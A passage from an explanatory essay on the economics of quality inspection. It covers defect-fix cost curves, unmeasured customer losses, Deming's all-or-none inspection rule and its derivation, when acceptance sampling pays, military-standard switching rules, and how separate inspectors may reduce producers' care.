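The projects were unusual, though. Most were small, with a median team of six people, and all used the Team Software Process, in which developers review their work at every stage. Two of the four researchers worked for the Software Engineering Institute, which developed the method. The teams removed 44% of their defects before they wrote any code, and these may have included the ones that would have taken much longer to fix later. The results for requirements defects are also less reassuring than the rest, since the slowest tenth took at least 42 minutes to fix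 in the first review and at least 126 in system testing. Fix times vary so much that a statistical test could easily miss a real doubling or tripling.

The data also stop before delivery, so they don't cover Varian's last and largest step. Menzies and colleagues reply that Boehm and others had reported steep increases well before delivery, and that these should have shown up in the data. That is a fair answer to Boehm's curve, but it doesn't establish what a recall costs a company. One of the older reports they cite, from the telecommunications firm Nortel in 1995, described a steep rise in cost between fixing software in system testing and patching it at the customer's site.

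A weaker claim still holds, but it depends on the product. A late fix is expensive when people have built other things on top of the defect. A car with a missing nut may have to be taken apart, whereas a programmer with modern tools may be able to change a line of code about as easily in March as in January. A defect that reaches the customer often also leads to transport costs, refunds and harm to the user. A manager who wants to use the claim in a budget needs figures from her own plant, because there is no good evidence for a general multiplier.

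### The costs nobody records

The most serious objection to these accounts is that they leave out the largest cost. A company records a return when a customer sends back a faulty telephone, but it has no such record when she doesn't complain, buys another brand next time and tells her friends why. Juran already listed lost sales among the avoidable costs, but they were the one item accounting departments could not readily measure. The survey of German-speaking manufacturers defined external failure as warranty costs, returned material and the related administration, so its average of 2.6% of sales excludes the cost of losing customers.

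In *Out of the Crisis*, Deming counted management by visible figures alone among the "deadly diseases" of Western firms. He credited the statistician Lloyd Nelson with observing that the most important figures for management are unknown or unknowable. Deming's first example was how much a happy customer adds to sales and how much an unhappy one takes away. He believed managers had to take account of such figures anyway. In his view, a company could cut its recorded quality costs every year and still be going out of business.

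Some consultants think the loss can be measured. John Goodman, the president of a quality research firm, estimated that a problem with a product reduces a customer's loyalty by about 20%. If 1,000 customers have a problem, the company risks losing 200 of them. If each brings $300 in profit, the loss would be up to $60,000, or $60 for every faulty item. That would raise the escape cost on the imaginary telephone line from $80 to $140. But the 20% is a rule of thumb applied to very different products, and not all customers at risk of leaving do leave.

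A cost that nobody can measure is also dangerous to include in a budget, because a manager can use it to justify any spending she likes. But she can work out how large it would have to be to change her decision. In the accounting textbook's example, each percentage point of defective items costs $16, of which $3 is lost sales. The cheapest error rate moves from 1.25% to zero once the total passes $30 a point. For that to happen, lost sales would have to exceed $17, nearly six times the figure in the accounts. That estimate may be far-fetched for a maker of cheap pens, but it is probably too low for a maker of heart valves.

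The objection strengthens the case for catching defects as well as for preventing them. If an unhappy customer costs much more than the accounts show, a plant that still makes defective items has more reason to inspect its output before shipping it.

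## The all-or-none rule: when to inspect everything and when to inspect nothing

A plant that buys parts has to decide whether to test them before fitting them. Testing costs money for every part, good or bad. Skipping the test costs nothing when the part is good, but when it is bad, workers have to open up the finished product, replace the part and test the product again. In chapter 15 of *Calidad, productividad y competitividad*, the Spanish edition of *Out of the Crisis*, Deming (1989) concludes that under certain conditions the cheapest policy is to inspect either every part or none. To apply this *all-or-none rule*, or kp rule, a manager needs only the average fraction of parts that are bad (p), the cost of testing one part (k1) and the cost of repairing and retesting a product that contains a bad part (k2).

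### Deriving the rule

If the plant inspects a randomly chosen part, it pays k1. With probability p the part is defective and the plant needs a good one instead. The replacement may also be defective, so the plant tests parts until it finds a good one, which takes 1/(1 − p) tests on average. The average cost of a replacement is therefore k = k1/(1 − p).

If the plant doesn't inspect the part, it pays nothing at first. But the finished product fails its final test with probability p. The plant then pays k2 to dismantle, repair and retest the product, plus k to find a good part.

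| Policy | Average cost per part |
|---|---|
| Inspect | k1 + pk |
| Don't inspect | pk2 + pk |

The replacement cost, pk, is in both rows, so it cancels. Inspecting is cheaper when k1 is less than pk2, or equivalently, when p is greater than k1/k2. Deming credits the statistician Alexander Mood with naming this ratio the break-even quality.

SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) describes a card game that teaches the rule. A player needs 15 good cards from a shuffled pack in which every club is defective, so p is 25%. In one version, k1 is $1 and k2 is $10, so break-even is 10%. A player who inspects everything turns over about 20 cards to get 15 good ones and pays about $20, including $5 for replacements. A player who inspects nothing lets through 3.75 clubs on average and pays $37.50 for them, plus $5 to find replacements, for a total of about $42.50. In the other version,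 k1 is $2 and k2 is $5, so break-even is 40%. Inspecting everything then costs about $40, and inspecting nothing costs about $29.

### Why a compromise costs more

A cautious manager might prefer to inspect some of the parts. Suppose she inspects a fraction f of them, chosen at random. Leaving out the replacement cost, which is the same whatever she does, the average cost per part is

C(f) = f × k1 + (1 − f) × pk2 = pk2 + f × (k1 − pk2)

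This is a straight line in f. If k1 is less than pk2, every inspection saves the same amount on average, so she should inspect everything. If k1 is greater than pk2, every inspection loses money on average, so she should inspect nothing. When p is exactly at break-even, the line is flat and it makes no difference how many parts she inspects.

One of Deming's examples is a company that made computer disks from aluminium blanks, about 2.5% of which had visible flaws. Inspecting a blank cost 7 cents, and a flawed blank that went into production wasted $11 of work. The company inspected 65 blanks from each lot of 1,000 and very rarely rejected a lot. Deming estimated that this approach cost 39 cents a blank, compared with about 40 cents for no inspection and 20 cents for full inspection. All three totals include some losses that inspection could not prevent. Because the company inspected only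 6.5% of its blanks, it got roughly 6.5% of the possible saving.

Partial inspection also costs more than the minimum when p is below break-even. In an example Deming adapted from William Latzko of the Irving Trust Company in New York, a subassembly cost $24 to test, and a defective one cost $780 to replace at final inspection. With 2% defective and break-even at 3.1%, inspecting nothing was cheapest, at $15.60 per subassembly. Deming claimed that sampling under Military Standard 105D, a set of US military tables, would double that cost. Sampling would raise the cost, but by his own formula it could not double it, because even testing every subassembly would cost only $24 each, about 54% more.

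### The assumptions

Deming assumes a single kind of part and a final test of the finished product before it leaves the plant. The product fails that test if the part is defective and otherwise passes. The supplier provides spare parts to replace the defective ones. Deming counts only the costs that change with the amount of inspection, so he leaves out fixed overheads.

He also assumes that the supplier's process is in statistical control. The average error rate then determines whether to inspect every lot or none, even if chance puts some lots above break-even and others below it. Testing a sample from each lot doesn't help decide whether to inspect the rest, because when a process is in control, the number of defective parts in a sample has no correlation with the number in the rest of the lot. Deming says that tossing coins would work just as well and be cheaper. If the error rate moves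 unpredictably from lot to lot, a sample does carry information about the rest, and sampling can be cheaper than inspecting everything or nothing.

Deming warned managers not to choose "no inspection" out of ignorance. He wanted them to keep a control chart based on a few parts and compare it with the supplier's chart.

The final test limits k2 to the cost of a repair inside the plant. If a defective part can get past that test, k2 must also include the lost sales that Deming considered unknowable.

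When a product has several kinds of part, a manager can apply the rule to each kind separately. She inspects a kind if its error rate is above its inspection cost per part divided by the cost of a failed product. But the risks still add up, as they did for the 201 parts of Shewhart's telephone. Deming concluded that a plant can afford to inspect only a few kinds of part, and that the others must be almost free of defects.

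The straight line depends on two further conditions. Each inspection must cost the same and work equally well however many the plant does. If inspectors have to work overtime or start to hurry as the number grows, the line bends, and the cheapest amount of inspection may lie between none and all. The manager must also be unable to tell which items are riskier. If parts from an old machine are defective more often than parts from a new one, she should treat them as two groups, and may find it cheapest to inspect all the parts from the old machine and none from the new one.

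### Television circuits and store transactions

A television manufacturer tested every integrated circuit it bought, at 30 cents per test. When Deming asked how many were bad, the engineer in charge checked his recent figures and answered one or two in 10,000, which makes p about 0.00015. The plant also tested each subassembly at the end of the line, where replacing a bad circuit cost $30. The break-even defect rate was therefore $0.30/$30, or 1%, far above the actual rate.

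Inspecting 10,000 circuits cost $3,000 and prevented $45 worth of repairs. The loss was just under 30 cents a circuit, or almost $18 for a television with 60 circuits, which Deming put at nearly 10% of the cost of making the set. The engineer had told Deming that the plant didn't need statistical quality control because it inspected everything. The engineer tested the circuits because the supplier lacked the equipment to test them strictly enough, although the supplier was evidently making them very well.

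This result holds even if the repair cost is only a rough estimate. At that error rate, letting a bad circuit through would have to cost $2,000 before testing every circuit broke even. A failure in a customer's home would certainly have cost more than $30, but hardly $2,000 when the whole set cost less than $200 to make.

Latzko gave an example with the opposite answer, which was to check everything. In a bank or a department store, where a transaction passes from one section to the next, checking it in one section cost 25 cents, and correcting an error later cost $500 on average. The break-even error rate was therefore $0.25/$500, or 0.05%. At least one transaction in 1,000 (0.1%) contained an error, so checking them all was cheapest. For 10,000 transactions, checking would cost $2,500 and avoid $5,000 of corrections, provided that the checkers found every error.

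The store made few errors by most standards, but each one was so expensive that checking everything still paid. Deming's other examples in the chapter also include several where full inspection was cheaper:

| Item | k1 | k2 | Break-even | Error rate | Cheapest policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Television circuits | $0.30 | $30 | 1% | 0.015% | Inspect none |
| Subassemblies | $24 | $780 | 3.1% | 2% | Inspect none |
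| Car engines | $20 | $960 | 2.1% | 2% | Almost a tie |
| Coated rods | $0.07 | $15 | 0.47% | 1% | Inspect all |
| Disk blanks | $0.07 | $11 | about 0.6% | 2.5% | Inspect all |
| Store transactions | $0.25 | $500 | 0.05% | 0.1% | Inspect all |

The rods were a real case, and Deming reproduced his memorandum to the company. It used 20,000 rods a week and expected to use twice as many. Inspecting them all would cost about 7 cents a rod, compared with 15 cents for inspecting none, a saving of nearly $1,600 a week. If the supplier could cut the error rate to one in 300, the company should stop inspecting. The break-even formula differs slightly here because the plant has to scrap the product instead of repairing it. The plant saves the cost of a replacement part, so break-even becomes k1/(k2 × (1 − p)), which makes little difference at error rates this low.

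Deming advised the engine manufacturer to keep testing every engine if 2% failed. That rate is just below break-even, so stopping the tests would have saved 80 cents an engine. But he says elsewhere in the chapter that near break-even he would inspect everything, because that is the quickest way to gather information. If a late repair cost $500 instead of $960, break-even would rise to 4%, and the manufacturer would save $10 an engine by not testing.

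So a manager cannot use the rule as a general argument against mass inspection. Deming himself told several plants to inspect everything until their error rates fell.

### When inspectors make mistakes

The rule in its simple form assumes that inspectors find every defect. If they find only a share s, each inspection saves s × pk2 on average instead of pk2. The break-even error rate rises to

k1/(s × k2)

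Deming noted that people who check transactions may find only half of the errors, or two thirds at best, but he did not include this in his calculation. With a detection rate of 50%, the store breaks even at an error rate of $0.25/(0.5 × $500), or 0.1%, which is the error rate in the example. For 10,000 transactions, the store would pay $2,500 for checking and another $2,500 to correct the five errors that the checkers missed, for a total of $5,000, the same as with no checking. If the checkers found two thirds of the errors, full checking would save about $830.

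Deming's remedy was to have two people do the same calculation independently and let a machine compare the results. If each makes one error in 1,000, both will be wrong about once in a million calculations, and they will seldom arrive at the same wrong answer. The second calculation and the comparison would have to cost less than about 42 cents a transaction to beat a checker who finds two thirds of the errors. The method fails if both people misread the same badly written figure, so Deming told them to stop and trace any figure they could misread.

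Two more costs push break-even higher. One is the cost of correcting a defect that an inspector has found, which can be written c. Deming left the replacement part out of k2 because the plant pays for it either way. A manager who counts everything an escaped defect costs, including the replacement, has to subtract what she would have spent on correcting it early. Inspection then saves k2 − c for each defect it finds. The other cost comes from false rejections. If inspectors reject a share a of the good items, and each such mistake costs u, inspection pays when

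p × s × (k2 − c) > k1 + (1 − p) × a × u

and the break-even error rate is

(k1 + au)/(s × (k2 − c) + au)

On the imaginary telephone line, k1 was $1.50 and k2 was $80. Suppose that it costs $10 to repair a defect found in the plant and $5 to retest a good telephone that an inspector has rejected. Break-even then rises as the manager counts more of the costs:

| Costs and mistakes included | Break-even error rate |
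|---|---|
| Perfect inspection, no correction cost | 1.9% |
| Inspectors find 90% of defects | 2.1% |
| Also $10 to correct each defect found | 2.4% |
| Also 2% of good telephones wrongly rejected, at $5 each | 2.5% |

The line's error rate was 1.4%, so inspecting nothing is cheaper in every row. But if the escape cost is $140, the figure that included lost customers, the break-even error rate with all the corrections falls to just under 1.4%. Full inspection is then cheaper by about four cents a telephone. The decision here depends more on the manager's estimate of what an unhappy customer costs than on how well her inspectors work.

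False rejections can matter more than this. If the telephone plant's inspectors caught 85% of defective telephones and rejected 35% of good ones, the rates for See's weapon inspectors, the plant would spend more on retesting good telephones than on the inspection itself, and the break-even defect rate would be above 5%.

Deming suggested putting about 200 items through both a cheap test and a more accurate one to find out how often the cheap test rejects good items and how often it passes bad ones. A cheap test that rejects many good items can still be useful if it passes no bad ones, because the plant then needs to give the accurate test only to the rejects. In his example, the cheap test cost 10 cents, the accurate one cost $1.20, and 40% of the items needed both, so the average cost was 58 cents, about half the cost of giving every item the accurate test. A lower inspection cost per item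 (k1) lowers the break-even error rate, so a plant with a cheaper test has reason to inspect everything at some error rates where it would otherwise have inspected nothing.

### Earlier models and factory experience

Deming popularized this reasoning but did not invent it, and his chapter cites work by Mood and others from the 1940s onwards. In the 1950s, Enell studied how to choose among the US military's sampling plans. He calculated the break-even rate as the inspection cost divided by the difference between k2 and the cost of repairing a defect once found, which is the formula above if inspectors are perfect. He also saw that sampling was not worth the trouble when quality was steady and well above or below break-even.

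*The Choice of Lot Inspection Plans on the Basis of Cost*, by Satterthwaite and Grad of General Electric, works out a similar "break-even quality" for whole lots. Satterthwaite and Grad point out that most items outside their specifications never cause trouble, because designers allow a margin of safety. The escape cost is therefore the cost of a complaint multiplied by the chance that such an item leads to one. If only a quarter of the defective telephones led to an $80 complaint, k2 would be $20, and break-even with perfect inspection would rise from 1.9% to 7.5%. Deming would have objected to the word "defective" here, because in his chapter a part that causes no trouble later is not defective, and a plant that rejects it should look again at its test.

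Satterthwaite and Grad added that correcting a defect often costs more than letting it go. In that case, inspection cannot pay at any error rate, because the plant would lose money on every defect it corrected. They thought this explained why engineers in most factories approved substandard material every day. The one reason they gave for inspecting such lots was to put pressure on the supplier.

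*Allocation of Screening Inspection Effort* (*Management Science*) extended the idea to a production line with several possible inspection points. In its model, when a plant can inspect any share of the items at each point, the total cost of inspection and scrap is generally lowest if the plant inspects everything at some points and nothing at others. The planner then has far fewer combinations to compare.

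Emmanuel Papadakis, who supervised work on quality systems and inspection technology, compared the rule with manufacturing practice in 1985. In the cases he analysed, plants did what the rule advised, and full inspection saved money where the error rate was above break-even. The plants were supposed to improve their processes until they could stop inspecting everything. In several cases they still had not done so after a long time, and he judged that full inspection "remains necessary indefinitely".

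These few cases, picked by a specialist in inspection, show that "inspect everything for now" can become a permanent policy even in a plant that means to end it, but they can't show how common this is. Papadakis also made the rule conditional on control charts monitoring the process continuously and on no batch made while the process was out of control reaching the inspectors, which many plants would find hard to guarantee.

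## When sampling beats both all and none

The all-or-none rule uses the average defect rate. If 0.6% of a plant's parts are defective and the break-even rate is 1%, the manager inspects nothing. But the 0.6% might come from many good batches and a few terrible ones. If a small sample could show her which batches are terrible, she could inspect every part in those and skip the rest, which would cost less than inspecting everything or nothing.

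### When all or none is the best policy

In 1994 the statisticians Scott Vander Wiel and Stephen Vardeman proved that all-or-none is optimal for a much wider class of inspection plans than Deming had considered. Others had already proved special cases. *The Analysis of a Simple Class of Multistage Inspection Plans*, for example, covers batches that pass through several production stages.

The general result requires items to be *independent and identically distributed*, meaning that each has the same chance of being defective and that knowing about one doesn't help predict another. It also requires the total cost to be a sum of costs that arise separately, and in the same way, for each item.

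Suppose an inspector has checked 50 items and is deciding whether to check the next. Under these conditions, her earlier findings don't change the odds that this item is defective, and what she does with it doesn't affect the cost of the others. She therefore faces the same choice as with the first item. If that one was worth inspecting, they all are, and a more elaborate plan, such as taking a second sample when the first is doubtful, cannot do better. This holds even if inspectors make mistakes, as long as the mistakes are also independent.

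The all-or-none rule can fail if costs don't add up item by item. For example, a supplier might owe a $5,000 penalty for any batch with more than ten defective items. Removing one defective item saves nothing if the batch has three, but $5,000 if it has eleven. The supplier might then want to inspect only until it is fairly sure the batch is within the limit.

The result can also fail if inspecting one item gives information about others. Acceptance sampling depends on this.

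### What a sample reveals about the rest of the batch

Alexander Mood proved in 1943 that a sample from a stable process gives no information about the items left in the batch, and Deming's remark about tossing coins rests on this theorem. Suppose a process makes 2% of its items defective, each independently of the others, and an inspector tests 100 items from a batch of 1,000. She expects two defective items but finds six. The other 900 still contain 18 defective items on average, just as a run of sixes with a fair die doesn't change the odds on later throws. Finding six therefore gives her no more reason to sort the rest than finding none would.

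Allison and Ude took this too far in 1991, when they argued in the magazine *Quality Australia* that a sample therefore contains no information about the batch. Barnett (1991), in *The Validity of Sampling Theory ... A Response*, replied that the batch includes the sample. If the inspector finds six defective items, she should expect 24 in the whole batch, and if she finds none, 18. But this helps her very little, because once she replaces the six with items she has tested, she should expect 18, the same number as if she had found none.

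Mood's result depends on batches differing only by chance, but they can be more alike than that. Deming borrows an example from the statistician I. D. Hill in which 20 machines make the same part and one of them makes only defective ones. A batch with one part from each machine always contains exactly one bad part. An inspector who finds it in a sample of ten should accept the other ten, since they must be good. If the sample is clean, she should sort the rest to find the bad part, which is the opposite of normal practice. Deming says such batches are not unusual. A press with 12 rotating stamps, one of them damaged, spoils almost exactly one piece in twelve.

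Presumably, batches more often differ by more than chance, because a tool breaks or a supplier changes its material. A bad sample then suggests that the rest of the batch is bad. An extreme case is a tank car of freshly stirred methanol. Any scoop is almost identical to any other, so one test is enough. Deming excluded materials like this from his rule.

### An example with two kinds of batch

Suppose a plant receives parts in batches of 1,000. Inspecting a part costs $1 and letting a defective one through costs $100, so inspection breaks even at a defect rate of 1%. The defect rate is 0.1% in 95% of batches and 10% in the other 5%, and nobody can tell which kind a batch is without inspecting some of its parts. The average defect rate is 0.595%, so under the all-or-none rule the plant would inspect nothing.

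Inspecting nothing costs $0.10 a part in a good batch and $10 a part in a bad one, which averages about $0.60. Inspecting everything costs $1 a part. A third policy is to inspect 20 parts from each batch, then inspect the other 980 if any of the 20 is defective.

In a good batch, all 20 sampled parts are fine with probability 0.999²⁰, or 98%. The plant then pays $20 for the sample and an average of $98 for the defective parts among the remaining 980. In the other 2% of cases, it sorts the batch unnecessarily and pays $1,000 in all. In a bad batch, the sample is clean with probability 0.9²⁰, or 12%, and the plant then lets through about 98 defective parts, at a cost of $9,800. In the other 88% of cases, it sorts the batch.

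| Policy | Cost per part, good batch | Cost per part, bad batch | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect nothing | $0.10 | $10.00 | $0.60 |
| Inspect everything | $1.00 | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| Test 20, sort if any is defective | $0.14 | $2.07 | $0.23 |

Sampling costs less than half as much as the better of the other two policies. If the manager knew in advance which batches were bad, she would pay about $0.145, so a sample of 20 gives her most of the possible savings.

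Sampling works because the result changes what she should expect of the other 980 parts. Before sampling, she expects 0.6% of them to be defective. After a clean sample, the chance that the batch is bad falls from 5% to 0.65%, and the expected defect rate of the rest falls to 0.16%, well below break-even. If she finds a defect, the chance that the batch is bad rises to 70% and the expected defect rate to about 7%, well above break-even.

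Suppose instead that every batch comes from one stable process with the same average error rate, 0.595%. The same sampling plan then costs $0.65 a part, compared with $0.60 for no inspection. The inspector still finds a defect in about 11% of the samples and sorts those batches, but by Mood's result they are no worse than the others. So a manager who knows only the average error rate cannot tell whether sampling will save or waste money.

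The sample doesn't have to be exactly the right size. With two kinds of batch, the average cost per part is:

| Parts tested per batch | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost per part | $0.60 | $0.32 | $0.23 | $0.21 | $0.23 | $0.30 | $0.44 | $1.00 |

Larger samples eventually cost more, partly because the inspector is more likely to find one of the few defective parts in a good batch and then sort the whole batch unnecessarily.

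The manager doesn't need to know exactly how many batches are bad either. Testing 20 parts is the cheapest of the three policies as long as bad batches make up between about 0.5% and 45% of the total. How bad they are matters more, because a small sample can catch very bad batches but is poor at finding those only slightly worse than break-even. If the error rate in the bad batches were 2% instead of 10%, a sample of 20 would miss two thirds of them. Sampling would then cost about $0.21 a part, compared with slightly less than $0.20 for no inspection.

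### Deciding after each item

An inspector can also use what she learns partway through a batch. *An Optimal Lot-Sizing and Offline Inspection Policy* (Anily and Grosfeld-Nir, 2006) models a manufacturer that makes a single batch to fill a customer's order. The machine starts in good condition but may go out of control at any unit, after which a larger share of its output is defective for the rest of the batch. The manufacturer delivers only units that have passed inspection, scraps the rest, and pays a penalty for every unit it fails to deliver.

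Suppose 95% of units are good while the machine is in control and 40% are good after it slips, and the chance of slipping is 2% for each unit. The inspector checks units in the order the machine made them. Before any inspection, the chance that the machine was in control when it made the first unit is 98%. If that unit is defective, the chance falls to 79% for the second unit, and if the second is defective too, it falls to 23% for the third. A good unit doesn't always raise the estimate, because the machine can slip before making the next one. If the first unit is good, the chance for the second is about 97%.

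Anily and Grosfeld-Nir proved that the inspector should keep checking as long as this probability stays above a threshold, which may depend on how many units the customer still needs and how many are left to check. She may therefore stop partway through the batch. Unlike the plant that sorts a batch when it finds defects, she stops when she finds too many, because she is looking for good units to deliver and the remaining units are no longer worth the cost of checking.

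### The argument over acceptance sampling

Deming wanted teachers and companies to drop the standard sampling plans, and he admitted that his own books on sampling had included them. He accepted that Dodge and Romig's tables had a clear purpose, to reach a given level of quality with as little inspection as possible. He could see no purpose in Military Standard 105D, except perhaps to penalize a supplier financially when its quality fell. The plans in 105D used no cost figures, so he wasn't surprised that they could be expensive. He also thought that a buyer who accepts up to 3% defective items is telling the supplier to send 97 good items and three bad ones in every hundred. He feared that most companies used the plans only because a contract required them.

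In one exercise, Deming asked readers to show that a large company's rule for its suppliers was futile. The company rejected a whole lot if a sample contained even one defective part, much like the plan in the two-batch example. Deming said that most lots would go into production anyway because the plant needed the parts, and that the all-or-none rule would be cheaper. But he made an exception for quality that was badly out of control and moved back and forth across break-even. In that case, it was best to inspect everything or use a rule devised by Joyce Orsini.

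Orsini's rule is for a process in what Deming called a state of chaos. The plant tests a sample and uses the result to decide whether to inspect the rest. Deming liked the rule because it was simple, and he thought the cost of any plan should include the trouble of applying it and the losses when people get it wrong. But he warned that every rule of this kind makes the inspectors' work unpredictable. In the two-batch example, they would test 20 parts from most batches and all 1,000 from about one in sixteen. The production manager would not know when the parts would be ready, and he might take them uninspected if he ran short. Deming therefore treated Orsini's rule as a stopgap until the plant and its supplier got the process under control.

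So Deming accepted that sampling is sometimes worthwhile, and some of the dispute was about how often his exception applies. In the mid-1980s Barlow and Zhang published a critique of his discussion, using Bayesian analysis to account for a manager's uncertainty about the error rate. Mood's result assumes that the rate is fixed, and the rule assumes that she knows it. If a new supplier's rate could be 0.1% or 10% and she doesn't know which, a sample is informative even if the supplier's process is stable, because a defect makes the higher rate more likely. This objection is sound, but it matters less over time, because after a few batches from a stable process she will have a good idea of the rate and can go back to inspecting everything or nothing.

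Hald (1978), in *On the Statistical Theory of Sampling Inspection by Attributes*, also defends the older plans on the grounds that their built-in limits protect against outliers. A plan that costs a little more than necessary in normal times may still be worth having for that protection, as the two-batch example illustrates. Deming's calculations for a stable process leave out this benefit because a stable process has no outliers.

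Puntel (1995), in *Sampling Plan for Incoming Material Inspection at Sanden*, reviewed the debate for a manufacturer of car air-conditioning compressors. He concluded that sampling still has a place as a defence, since well-run processes sometimes go out of control and carriers sometimes damage the goods. He also found the all-or-none rule hard to use. It requires cost figures from several departments and an accurate error rate, which can take more inspection than the company normally does. An analyst who is unsure of the escape cost may overestimate it, and full inspection then becomes the usual practice. This is plausible, but a sampling plan chosen to minimize cost would need the same figures.

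Puntel also argues, mistakenly, that Mood's theorem counts against control charts as much as against acceptance sampling, because both use samples. The theorem applies only to someone who already knows that the process is stable and uses the sample to judge the rest of a batch. It doesn't prevent workers from using a control chart's sample to find out whether the process has changed.

Vardeman defended the role of inspection in a 1986 article, eight years before he and Vander Wiel published their proof. A case in Vardeman and Jobe's *Statistical Methods for Quality Assurance* (2015) shows why someone might support both sides. One of the two visited a plant where more than 80 people were making integrated circuits and only 14% of the chips were good. The plant first tested and sorted the finished chips, but this could not produce enough good ones. A team then improved the raw materials, adjusted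 the process and removed bad wafers early. The share of good chips rose to 65%, with only eight technicians. The plant still had to test the finished chips because some were bad.

This is good evidence for improving the process first and inspecting afterwards, but not for acceptance sampling in particular. With 35% of the chips still defective, the plant would have needed to test all of them unless testing was very expensive.

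*Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives* (Baudin, 2017) describes how some manufacturers, instead of sampling, accept shipments uninspected from trusted suppliers and check everything from the others until they improve. The best car-parts makers can deliver a million units in a row without a defect. At one defect per million, which was Sanden's target for its suppliers, an inspector who tested 100 parts from each batch would find a defect about once in 10,000 batches, so sampling could show only that something had gone badly wrong.

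### Why "inspect nothing" still needs some inspection

A manager who inspects nothing has no way of knowing whether the error rate that justified her decision is still correct. Besides the control chart, Deming wanted companies to look at all incoming materials, perhaps skipping some lots, and to keep separate records for each supplier. These checks have a different purpose from acceptance sampling, because they are meant to show whether the process has changed. (They may also deter carelessness, which is a separate argument for them.)

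Such checks are often cheap. In the two-batch example, testing 20 parts in 1,000 costs 2 cents a part, averaged over all the parts. If the supplier's process slipped from 0.1% defective to 10% and stayed there, the inspector would have an 88% chance of finding a defect in the first bad batch. If it slipped only to 2%, her chance would be 33% per batch, and she would need three batches on average to find one. Complaints from the assembly line might also alert her, but each defective part that reaches the line costs the plant $100.

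The error rate itself is harder to measure when defects are very rare. If one part in 5,000 is defective, an inspector has to check about 80,000 parts to find 16 defective ones. Even then, Deming points out, the estimate has a standard error of 25%, and the process may have changed while she was collecting the data. For far lower error rates, he thought inspecting finished products could never be enough. He recommended control charts of the parts' dimensions instead, with workers measuring perhaps four consecutive parts 25 times a day. A company deciding how many clean audits to require before it stops reviewing an AI agent's work has a similar problem, and it may have nothing like a part's dimensions to measure instead.

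Another approach is to decide in advance how recent results will change the amount of inspection. The best known *switching rules* are those in Military Standard 105D, which Brown and Rutemiller, in *An Analysis of the Long Range Operating Characteristics*, describe and test. The buyer first sets an *acceptable quality level*, a percentage of defective items at which most batches should pass. Inspectors begin with normal inspection and switch as follows:

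| Change | Condition |
|---|---|
| Normal to tightened | Two of any five consecutive batches fail |
| Tightened to normal | Five consecutive batches pass |
| Tightened to stopping sampling | Ten consecutive batches remain on tightened inspection |
| Normal to reduced (optional) | Ten consecutive batches pass with few defects in total, and production is steady |
| Reduced to normal | The number of defects in a sample exceeds a set limit |

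Under tightened inspection, the sample is usually the same size as in normal inspection, but the inspector allows fewer defects in it. Reduced inspection uses a much smaller sample. Brown and Rutemiller assume that when sampling stops, the plant inspects every item in the next ten batches and then returns to normal inspection.

Japanese manufacturers in particular complained that the rules were too hard on suppliers whose quality was acceptable. Brown and Rutemiller calculated how often batches would pass in the long run, and their results partly support the complaint. Compared with large samples, small samples reject more batches from acceptable suppliers, but they also pass more batches from poor ones. If the acceptable level is 0.4% defective and a supplier is exactly at that level, 83% of its batches would pass under the plan with the smallest samples they examined, and 98% under the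 plan with the largest. If 1.2% of the supplier's items were defective, three times the acceptable level, 40% of its batches would pass under the first plan and 13% under the second.

But these figures don't measure the main benefit of switching. Brown and Rutemiller assumed a constant error rate, as was customary, and at a constant rate the batches that fail are no worse than the ones that pass. Switching rules help when the rate changes, because a run of failed batches is then a reason to inspect the next ones more closely.

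The rules stayed in use despite Deming's criticism. The US Department of Defense cancelled the military standard in 1995 and adopted a civilian one, Z1.4, in its place. Cook compared the two on his website and found them remarkably similar, including an identical table of samples for tightened inspection.

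## Separate inspectors and the producer's responsibility for quality

The third charge against mass inspection is that it leads to more defects, because people take less care when they know somebody else will check their work. The calculations so far leave out this possible effect. They assume that a plant that makes 2% of its items defective does so whether it inspects everything or nothing.

### How care could decline

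Suppose a worker drills holes in metal plates, and a separate department inspects the plates before they leave the plant. When a customer complains about a bad plate, the plant manager asks the head of inspection how it got out, and nobody asks the driller. Deming (1975) blamed managers for this arrangement in *On Some Statistical Aids Toward Economic Production*. He wrote that they turn quality over to a quality control department whose staff try hard but often lack the necessary competence, and that the managers never know the difference.

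The driller's foreman then judges him by the number of plates he finishes. If he slows down to place a hole properly, he finishes fewer plates, and nobody measures the improvement in his work. In 1971 Deming listed an emphasis on quantity among the faults that only management can correct. In his twelfth point for management, as reproduced in the Institute for Manufacturing's *Deming's 14 points*, he asks for supervisors' responsibility to change "from sheer numbers to quality".

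The driller also learns about his mistakes late, if at all. Deming imagined telling such a worker that 3% of the holes he drilled last week were so far off centre that they caused scrap. The worker can't tell how much of the 3% is his own fault. If he is conscientious, he will keep adjusting his work to try to improve it, and probably make it worse. Deming wanted inspectors to send each worker's results to him quickly, on a control chart. Without that, taking care reduces the driller's output and brings no result he can see, so he takes less care.

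A plant can keep separate inspectors and still avoid most of this by returning each bad plate to the driller within the hour and judging his foreman by quality as well as output. The argument therefore counts more against a common way of organizing inspection than against inspection itself. Its last step, that workers take less care, is the hardest to measure, and Deming supported it mainly with his experience as a consultant.

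How much would care have to fall to make inspection pointless? Suppose the driller makes 2% of his plates defective without inspection, and inspectors would catch 80% of the bad ones. His error rate would have to rise fivefold, to 10%, before customers received as many bad plates as they would with no inspection at all. But the plant could lose money much sooner. If inspecting a plate costs $0.50, correcting a bad one $10 and letting one escape $50, the costs for 10,000 plates are:

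| Policy | Error rate | Bad plates that escape | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No inspection | 2% | 200 | $10,000 |
| Inspect all, same care | 2% | 40 | $8,600 |
| Inspect all, less care | 3% | 60 | $10,400 |

In this example, inspection stops saving money once the error rate passes about 2.8%, so a modest loss of care can cancel the saving, even though customers still get far fewer bad plates. Inspection can also make people more careful if they have to answer for what the inspectors find. Economists have modelled this effect.

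### When several people sign for the same job

Deming thought inspectors could lose their sense of responsibility too. In *Out of the Crisis* he argued that two inspectors may be less reliable than one, because each depends on the other to do the job. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. Baudin mentions this effect as one of Deming's reasons for considering inspection a poor filter for defects.

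If one inspector finds 80% of defects, adding a second, independent inspector would make the result worse only if each one's detection rate fell below about 55%. Two people who both examine the item are unlikely to slacken that much just because they trust each other.

People can sign a form without examining anything. An inspector who signs because he sees a colleague's name above his own detects no defects, and a form with five signatures may record only one inspection. Deming's warning is therefore most convincing for signed approvals.

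### What the worker cannot change

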